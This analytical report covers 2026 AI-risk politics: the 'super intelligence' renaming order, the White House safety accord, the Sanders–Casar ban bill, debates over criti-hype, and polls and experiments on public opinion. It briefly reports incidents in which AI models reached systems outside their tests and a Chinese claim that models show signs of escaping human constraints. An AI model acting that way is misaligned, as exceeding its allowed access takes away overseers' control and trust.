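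The same day, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, and that the country had one. Grech (2026) reports the post in *Dario Is Right*, along with an earlier remark in which Trump called the essay's premise a gift to China. On 17 September, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had spoken up for the slowdown since Trump attacked it.

Trump's suggestion that China was behind the warnings is hard to reconcile with the fact that more than a thousand employees of the companies concerned had asked for much the same thing in July. His point about competition is more serious, because the American lead would shrink if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not. Amodei claimed that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the lead, but he could promise that only if Chinese developers also slowed or were far enough behind.

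Huang was less dismissive than Trump. He said predictions that AI could end the world were "not grounded in science", but also that Coxon had shown "great courage" and that companies should slow down if they felt they were losing control. He had made his best-known attack on the warnings the week before, at a Goldman Sachs conference. Speaking about alarm over cybersecurity, which he thought helped security firms, he said, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," and asked who would not want customers to be hysterical about their product. The remark obviously applies to AI companies too, but it was not a reply to Amodei, who had not yet published the essay.

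### "Super intelligence" becomes the official name

On 23 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which made "super intelligence" the government's name for AI.

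Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" changes little except the name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites and policy documents, but that it covers whatever American law already defines as AI. That definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants kept the old wording.

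People who warned about superintelligence meant future machines that might escape human control. President Trump applied the word to all AI and left out the danger. Whether or not he intended it, this could make the debate about a ban harder to follow, because in the government's vocabulary a law against superintelligence now sounds like a law against every AI product. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

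Huang promoted the new name, "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang used it repeatedly on a panel and corrected himself when he said "AI" by mistake. Although Huang thought the predictions of doom were unscientific, he was willing to tell customers that his chips ran super intelligence.

### The White House accord

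Trump signed the order on the day of a White House lunch with technology executives, at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for developers of the most advanced models to monitor them for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

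The outside auditor resembles the evaluators in Amodei's first step, but they would have had continuing access and examined how companies trained their models. The accord has no limits on the rate of progress comparable to those in his second step, which were the point of the essay. It also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

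Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

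The warnings probably had some influence on the accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay and took up one of his ideas. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests, and the accord's language on hacking seems to respond to these. The incidents would have needed a response even if Amodei had written nothing. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to Stan's summary of Politico's account, and Huang helped win support for it. Both men had largely dismissed talk of existential risk. They may have backed a voluntary pact because they wanted to improve safety anyway, or to show Congress that a law was unnecessary.

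### The ban bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban needs a provision like this because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late if the danger was real. But the provision also exposes the bill to the objection in the title of a Reason article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

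In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei had also been moving towards legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, goes through the principles for new laws in Amodei's sequel, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Casar and Amodei had started from very different positions, but both now wanted the law to restrain recursive self-improvement, Casar by banning it and Amodei by limiting its speed.

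The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again demanded a ban. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump, who called the danger a hoax, can veto what they pass.

### China's warnings and talks with China

Amodei's third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, has only modest precedents. After Bletchley, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was useful and probably easy to make, because neither president wanted to hand that decision to a machine. An agreement on superintelligence would have to limit how capable each country's models could become, which this one did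 not do.

Such an agreement became slightly easier to imagine in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

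The essay matters for the theory that each country races because it fears the other will. An American official who took it at face value should put a lower probability on China racing for superintelligence no matter what the United States did. But an official who agrees with Trump could read it as an attempt to frighten Americans into slowing down. The essay alone can't show which reading is right, because China would gain from publishing it whether or not it was sincere. Limits imposed by China on its own developers would be much better evidence. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but such domestic rules could be strict about safety without slowing developers down.

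### Warnings that reached the statute book

The 2023 warnings had the clearest legal effects, though these took years. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote their own open letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming claims but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for the large models behind chatbots. The final act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. But EU governments had already included general-purpose AI in their draft in December 2022, so the pause letter may have strengthened these rules but did not put the subject on the agenda.

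The connection is more direct in California, where the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

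A campaign by people who feared extinction led to a law, but a much weaker one than they had wanted. The law requires companies to describe how they handle the danger. It doesn't stop them from building anything, and neither does any American federal law passed since the warnings of 2026.

### Whether warnings advertise AI

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism based on promoters' claims about a technology's power, but predicting harm instead of benefit. He was thinking mainly of academics and journalists. When critics apply the word to AI executives, they also attribute a commercial motive to them, because the executives sell the technology.

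Fear can help sell a product. If a company announces that its model can find weaknesses in any bank's computers, banks learn that the model is powerful and that they need protection, which the company may be able to provide. The warning works as an advertisement only if customers also believe that the company has the danger under control. Warning that a product may kill everyone is usually bad advertising, and a buyer who believed it might support a ban.

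Warnings may also raise a company's value. Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was also boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products, and thought Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned. Karpf observed that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November. In January, Quartz had similarly complained that an earlier Amodei essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

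Basu pointed to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That contrast is poor evidence of salesmanship, because American companies must disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue over omissions. A careful lawyer would have wanted the warning included whether or not it made the shares more attractive.

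The best argument for criti-hype is that regulation can help the company that is already ahead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. If a new rule makes every company improve its models at half the speed, the rival will need twelve months instead of six to reach Anthropic's present level. Embedded evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. In 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. He became convinced that it was necessary once Anthropic was ahead. He plausibly attributes the change to the progress of the models, but his company's position changed at the same time.

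Whether a rule protects the leading AI company depends on how the government writes it. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would hurt the leader most, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. SB 53 likewise puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Whether Amodei would accept rules of this kind would help show if he is protecting his lead, as some people suspect.

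In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at those models, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics can argue that a company that only wanted to look responsible would act as OpenAI did, calling for regulation but opposing a specific bill, though OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one national law to fifty state ones.

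### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The theory that warnings are advertisements fits some speakers much better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most successful companies in the world. Academics and nonprofits can gain attention, and sometimes money for safety research, from a warning, but they don't sell chatbots.

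Resigning is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon may have been sincerely mistaken about the danger, just as the researchers of the 1950s were about how soon they would build human-level AI. But the resignations do rule out the idea that all such warnings are marketing.

People warning about superintelligence have asked for a six-month pause, outside inspectors, a speed limit and a ban. Most of these would reduce the income of the companies involved if a government imposed them, and someone who wanted only to impress customers could have described the danger without asking for anything. Investors seem to have understood the risk to income, since AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Altman said at the end of September that OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although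 Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Stan, relaying a report in The Wall Street Journal, writes that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House lunch, and that Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. If the warnings had promoted the whole AI industry, his competitors would have had little reason to object. They could still have thought that he was helping Anthropic at their expense by presenting it as the one careful company among reckless ones.

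### The interests of those who dismissed the danger

Huang's dismissal of the warning deserves as much scrutiny as Amodei's decision to give it, because Huang had at least as much at stake. Lawfare advised policymakers in January to read Amodei with healthy scepticism because he had "significant skin in the game". A slowdown would have reduced demand for Nvidia's chips, and Stan reports that Huang wanted no new AI laws at all. Trump also had a stake. He had campaigned for data centres despite local opposition and, in Basu's view, increasingly treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Huang and Trump spoke at the All-In Summit, an offshoot of a podcast that Sacks, Trump's adviser and a technology investor, helped to found.

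A listener who knows these speakers' interests learns little from them, even after hearing both sides, as with a defence contractor who warns of a rival's plans. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is serious. The official believes that Amodei would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were serious and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The official also believes that Huang would dismiss it 90 percent of the time if it were serious and 95 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing both men, the official should think the chance is about 31 percent.

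Someone who distrusts Amodei because he has shares to sell therefore can't treat Huang's dismissal as a reason for calm. The official would do better to read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident or to send inspectors. The official can also look for remarks that go against the speaker's interest, such as Huang's statement that companies should slow down if they felt out of control. A pause at a large AI laboratory would reduce Nvidia's sales. The statement also gave Amodei's side part of what it wanted, since he and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had just said they were worried about control.

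## Polls and experiments on public opinion

By 2026, voters had heard politicians promise to win the AI race, executives promise superintelligence and researchers warn of extinction. Unlike officials, voters who trust neither Amodei nor Huang can't send inspectors. Polls show what people thought after hearing these claims, and experiments help show how much the claims influenced their views.

### Who Americans think is ahead

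In June 2026, 36 percent of American adults thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was ahead. Another 18 percent considered the two about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 people.

American companies' models rank first in independent rankings, so most people who named a leader chose the country in second place. They weren't necessarily wrong, because Pew asked about "developing artificial intelligence" and some respondents may have been thinking of factory robots or surveillance cameras. But Pew didn't ask for their reasons, and since a third of the public said they were unsure, many of the others were probably guessing.

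Using AI products doesn't seem to change the impression much. Chatbot users were more likely than other people to put the United States ahead (16 percent versus 9 percent), but 36 percent of each group chose China.

Promises of American dominance in AI have convinced few people that the country is ahead, even in the president's own party. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 17 percent thought the United States was ahead and 30 percent thought China was. The promises may even have had the opposite effect, because repeatedly insisting that America must beat China implies that it might not.

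However, Americans already rated Chinese AI research slightly higher than American research in 2018, before most of these speeches. In June of that year, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They asked half of them to rate American AI research, and the other half to rate Chinese research, compared with other industrialised countries. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 46 percent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 53 percent rated Chinese research that highly. The difference in average scores was small, 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3, according to the centre's *Additional data analysis results*. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up might have caused it. Their question was too different from Pew's to calculate a trend, but the belief that China is strong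 in AI is clearly older than DeepSeek.

### Wanting to lead and paying for it

Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

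A year earlier, the research institute RAND had reported what looks like much greater enthusiasm. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes how 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND asked whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and concluded that the answer was "a resounding yes".

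The Pew and RAND results are more similar than their headlines. In Pew's poll, 77 percent said leading was at least "somewhat important", close to the 72 percent who answered above the midpoint of RAND's scale. Pew found that 43 percent chose one of the stronger answers, slightly more than the 37 percent who chose RAND's top score. Both results are consistent with a public in which about four in ten people care a great deal about leading and another third care moderately. The headlines can differ because an organisation can emphasise the first group or combine the two.

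RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, but were no more worried than others about China leading. It inferred that the worry came from a general sense of rivalry with China and had little to do with AI itself. If so, a speech about the AI race may affect listeners mainly by reminding them of China, whatever they believe about the technology.

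*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and protecting America's lead, rather than just rate how important leadership is. A majority preferred stricter rules, even if they might let China take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

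The same firm had asked about both goals in March 2025. Most voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive. Voters can consistently want both, so a poll has to make them choose to find out which matters more to them.

Even the forced choice is hard to interpret, because few respondents think the United States has a lead to lose. Anyone who thinks the lead is already gone can choose strict rules without giving anything up. Others may doubt that safety rules would slow American companies enough to matter. The Change Research polls are therefore good evidence that most voters want rules despite the argument about China, but weaker evidence that they would accept Chinese superiority if they were convinced that rules would lead to it.

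### Wording and sponsors

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulating advanced AI, tested how much the alternative offered in a poll question affects the answer. It asked 1,007 likely voters about banning a local data centre. 57 percent chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that the ban was worded identically in both questions.

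Both figures are accurate, and a campaigner could quote either. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a neutral answer in its survey, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent took neither side. Many people who seem to support or oppose a ban when forced to choose may not have had an opinion until someone asked.

Questions about general worry vary in the same way. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found 80 percent of respondents concerned about AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more concerned about the risks or more excited about the growth of AI, 56 percent chose concern and 18 percent excitement. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which voters had to pick one of four descriptions of AI. "A big threat" got 36 percent, "concerning"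 35, "intriguing" 21 and "exciting" 8. The two negative answers total 71 percent, but about half of those voters chose the milder one.

A sponsor with a stake in a poll's result can influence it through the choice of question, without falsifying anything. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. Its question described the standards as measures to keep AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the absence of regulation as leaving all responsibility to users. Few people would defend the second option as described. If an industry group had asked about rules that raise prices or delay new medicines, the result would probably have been closer.

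Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports another poll, in which safeguards for AI were more popular than leading China in technology. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants to protect copyright. Its members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The result may still be accurate, but it would be more convincing if a poll commissioned by a group with less to gain found the same.

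*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic study of seven countries, also reports broad support for regulating AI in all of them. Support was highest in Britain and in the two countries supposedly racing each other, China and the United States, though Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise a policy their government favours. Respondents' political ideology made no detectable difference. In a *choice experiment*, which shows people alternative policies with randomly varied features, those who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety than on innovation.

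Most Americans want more regulation of AI, according to polls with very different sponsors. The size of that majority is much less certain. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings of the question, all written by the institute.

### A test of arms-race messages

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on the effect of framing AI development as a race. The survey's age matters because it predates ChatGPT, and most respondents had probably heard little about AI competition. Their unfamiliarity also makes the experiment useful, because people who haven't heard an argument before should be easier to persuade.

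All 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead, and saw a quotation from a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project". A third read that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and that Elon Musk considered competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read the same paragraph about accidents and then a more hopeful quotation from Stephen Hawking, who had warned about AI but thought researchers could use it for the good of the world.

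Respondents then gave their opinion of two policies. The shares below combine those who agreed strongly or somewhat, and come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*.

| Additional message | US should invest more in military AI | US should work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Danger of war (Musk) | 46% | 50% |
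| Danger and hope (Hawking) | 50% | 51% |

The message urging America to stay ahead had no detectable effect on support for military investment, though support was slightly lower in that group than in the control group. The message about war reduced support. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the reduction as 27 percent, which is easy to misread because the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points.

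The 27 percent seems to be a relative change in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe coded the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. If people who answered "I don't know" receive the average score, the mean was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 after the message about war, a fall of roughly 27 percent. But this percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would give means of 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of under 5 percent. The centre's *Executive summary* describes the effect more sensibly, as a slight decrease.

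Even that slight decrease could be luck. The experiment compared three messages with the control group on two policies, for a total of six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would be statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, treating the comparisons as independent). The Hawking message contained the same paragraph about accidents but didn't reduce support for military spending.

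Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measured only the effect of also reading that America should win it, so it doesn't show that talk of an arms race has no influence. The opening paragraph about the race may already have produced most of the effect on opinion. To measure that, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read nothing about a race.

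The answers also suggest that people don't see the race as a choice between fighting and cooperating. Respondents who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. Voters who held both opinions could agree with both hawkish and conciliatory speeches.

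Newer surveys, like those from Change Research, have mostly asked people to weigh competition with China against safety. These surveys measure how persuasive the race argument is once everyone has heard it. An experiment that presented the argument to a randomly chosen half of a group of people who have used modern AI would be more informative.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Jascha Bareis, the editors of *Nature* and others have argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on 10,800 people to test whether the warnings have this effect on the public, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

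The researchers recruited participants online between February and June 2024, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about present harms, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

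The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the rating for present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. This suggests that an alarming story about AI can make people somewhat more worried about AI in general.

One result favoured the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and in so many tests a few differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They ran the third experiment on 4,800 new people, partly to check such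 findings, and the difference disappeared.

This is good evidence that worrying about one danger of AI doesn't make people worry less about the others. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, so the headlines hadn't reversed their priorities.

Participants rated each danger separately, so they could take one more seriously without taking another less seriously, but institutions often have to trade one off against another. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on hiring software, even if its members still care about both. The complaint in Noema was about this kind of distraction, which a survey of the public can't test. Hoes was suitably careful when she summarised the work in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion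 of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones.

### Slogans, articles and a lecture

How far an experiment shifts opinion depends a good deal on how much people read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences, one suggesting that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and another that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw neither sentence, 59 percent after the hopeful one and 55 percent after the frightening one. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films, but the pictures made no difference.

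Longer texts had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it could make them worse. On seven-point scales, the negative article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The positive article increased support for development by 0.24 points but didn't reduce support for regulation.

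These effects are probably close to the largest that one article can have, because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds reading it. The exclusion also makes the comparison with the control group less reliable, since that group had no article to read and the researchers couldn't exclude its impatient members in the same way. Still, the negative article changed support for AI development by well over twice as much as the positive one. If that is generally true, companies that promote AI with both promises and warnings are taking a risk with public opinion.

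Promising a particular benefit may do more to weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI. Claims that a country leads in AI or that machines will surpass people may not have the same effects.

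The most intensive treatment was a live event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then a moderator put counterarguments to him for another 35 before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, among the 89 people who answered questions both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

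The median estimate rose by much more, from 50 to 70 percent, but mostly because of the answer choices. People picked ranges such as 40–60 percent, so the median could only stay the same or jump a whole range. Most respondents (61 percent) didn't change their answer.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, raising them by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. This is plausible, since the experts had presumably heard Soares's arguments already.

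The Harvard survey had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The respondents were also not typical of the public, since they had chosen to spend an evening hearing an argument that superintelligence will kill everyone. Before the talk, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some may also have given higher answers afterwards because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. The survey suggests only that an hour of argument can moderately change the views of some interested people for at least a few minutes.

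### Which warnings people find persuasive

An argument can worry people without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

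This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the low-ranked ones had any effect. A message about extinction could make someone more likely to sign a petition and still lose every time to one about their children. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled the mental health average well below that of the theme's other two messages.

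Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, and they had already argued for talking about everyday harms. But they also believe that the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. Their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely, but it fits less well with the idea that talk of extinction is excellent publicity.

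Who gives the warning also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round in which the firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Respondents supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

That last result weakens one step in the theory that warnings shape policy through public opinion. If people who dismiss the catastrophe support the same rules as people who fear it, frightening more people may not add many supporters, though it could make existing supporters care more.

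### One exposure and years of repetition

The experiments mostly found small effects, but reading five headlines in a survey is very different from hearing about the AI race every week for years. Repeated exposure could matter much more than a single exposure, or hardly at all.

Suppose a set of headlines raises someone's concern by 0.25 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, and half of any effect wears off each week. A person who saw a similar set every week would eventually be about 0.5 points more concerned just after reading each new set (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on). If nothing wore off, concern would keep rising. If people stopped reacting to headlines they had seen before, the increase would never go much above 0.25 points. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by surveying people minutes after they read the headlines.

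Years of publicity also affect the control group. By 2024 most participants had probably come across the extinction statement or the pause letter, so Hoes and Gilardi were comparing people who had heard such warnings with people who had heard them and then saw five more. The Harvard results suggest that prior exposure matters, since people who already knew the arguments changed their views least. What people heard before an experiment could therefore have had a large effect on their views even if the experiment itself had a small one.

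Outside experiments, people usually also hear the other side. A voter who reads Amodei's essay may hear Trump call the danger a hoax two days later. People also choose what to read, so warnings tend to reach those who already take them seriously, as at Harvard. Both factors make real publicity less effective than experiments suggest. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which would help slogans about winning a race.

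Polls over time give some idea of how repeated claims about AI have affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share held steady despite the prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. By contrast, the share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in a year, to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, as ArcaMax reported.

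Executives had been making dramatic predictions about both extinction and jobs, so the difference is hard to explain by publicity alone. People could see AI doing office work and read about graduates struggling to find jobs, but no comparable events had pointed to extinction. This suggests that people are influenced most by claims about AI when events seem to confirm them. However, this compares only two trends, and the polls on losing control stop before the incidents of 2026.

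The recent predictions also did not create the expectation that machines would soon match people. In the 2018 survey, more than four years before ChatGPT, the median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. A median so close to 50 percent may mean that many respondents had no idea, but it makes it unlikely that Altman and Amodei persuaded a sceptical public to expect human-level AI.

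### Why opinion need not reach policy

In an AI Policy Institute poll, only 16 percent of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 70 percent wanted states to keep at least some authority. Among Republicans, 20 percent supported a complete bar. The House had nevertheless voted for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump later pursued much the same aim by executive order.

That poll's sponsor wants regulation, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between voters and the administration. The race argument, which leading politicians in both parties accept, helps explain this gap. In a farewell address that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, Joe Biden warned that AI could create new threats but also insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world". A claim can therefore influence policy by persuading a few hundred people in Washington, even if it doesn't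 persuade most voters.

Politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't base its votes on the issue. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and found that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbying and officials' own views tend to decide the outcome.

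Voters also need candidates who disagree about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested rival political narratives about AI's effect on the economy in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, to find out why AI hadn't become a strongly polarising issue. They found that people wanted policies that politicians weren't offering. Annenberg similarly concluded that the American public was waiting to see what politicians would do, and that either party could benefit by convincing people it had the right approach.

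Legislators can't tell from broad support for "mandatory standards" which standards to write. A politician could satisfy most respondents with a strict licensing law or a mild duty to publish safety plans, and companies have a strong incentive to push for the mild version. The public is unlikely to follow the difference closely.

Data centres may be an exception, because people can object to one nearby without having a view on superintelligence or China. Annenberg found that 31 percent of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area, more than the 21 percent who supported them at all. Residents can take their objections to a local council, where a few dozen angry people may have more influence than a national majority has in Congress.

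## Company claims, share prices and private investment

Share prices are good evidence of whether people took a claim about AI seriously enough to act on it, because investors can lose a lot of money by believing an empty claim, while poll respondents lose nothing. Prices are weaker evidence of whether the claim changed what companies did. To find that out, researchers have to compare what managers say with records of hiring and spending.

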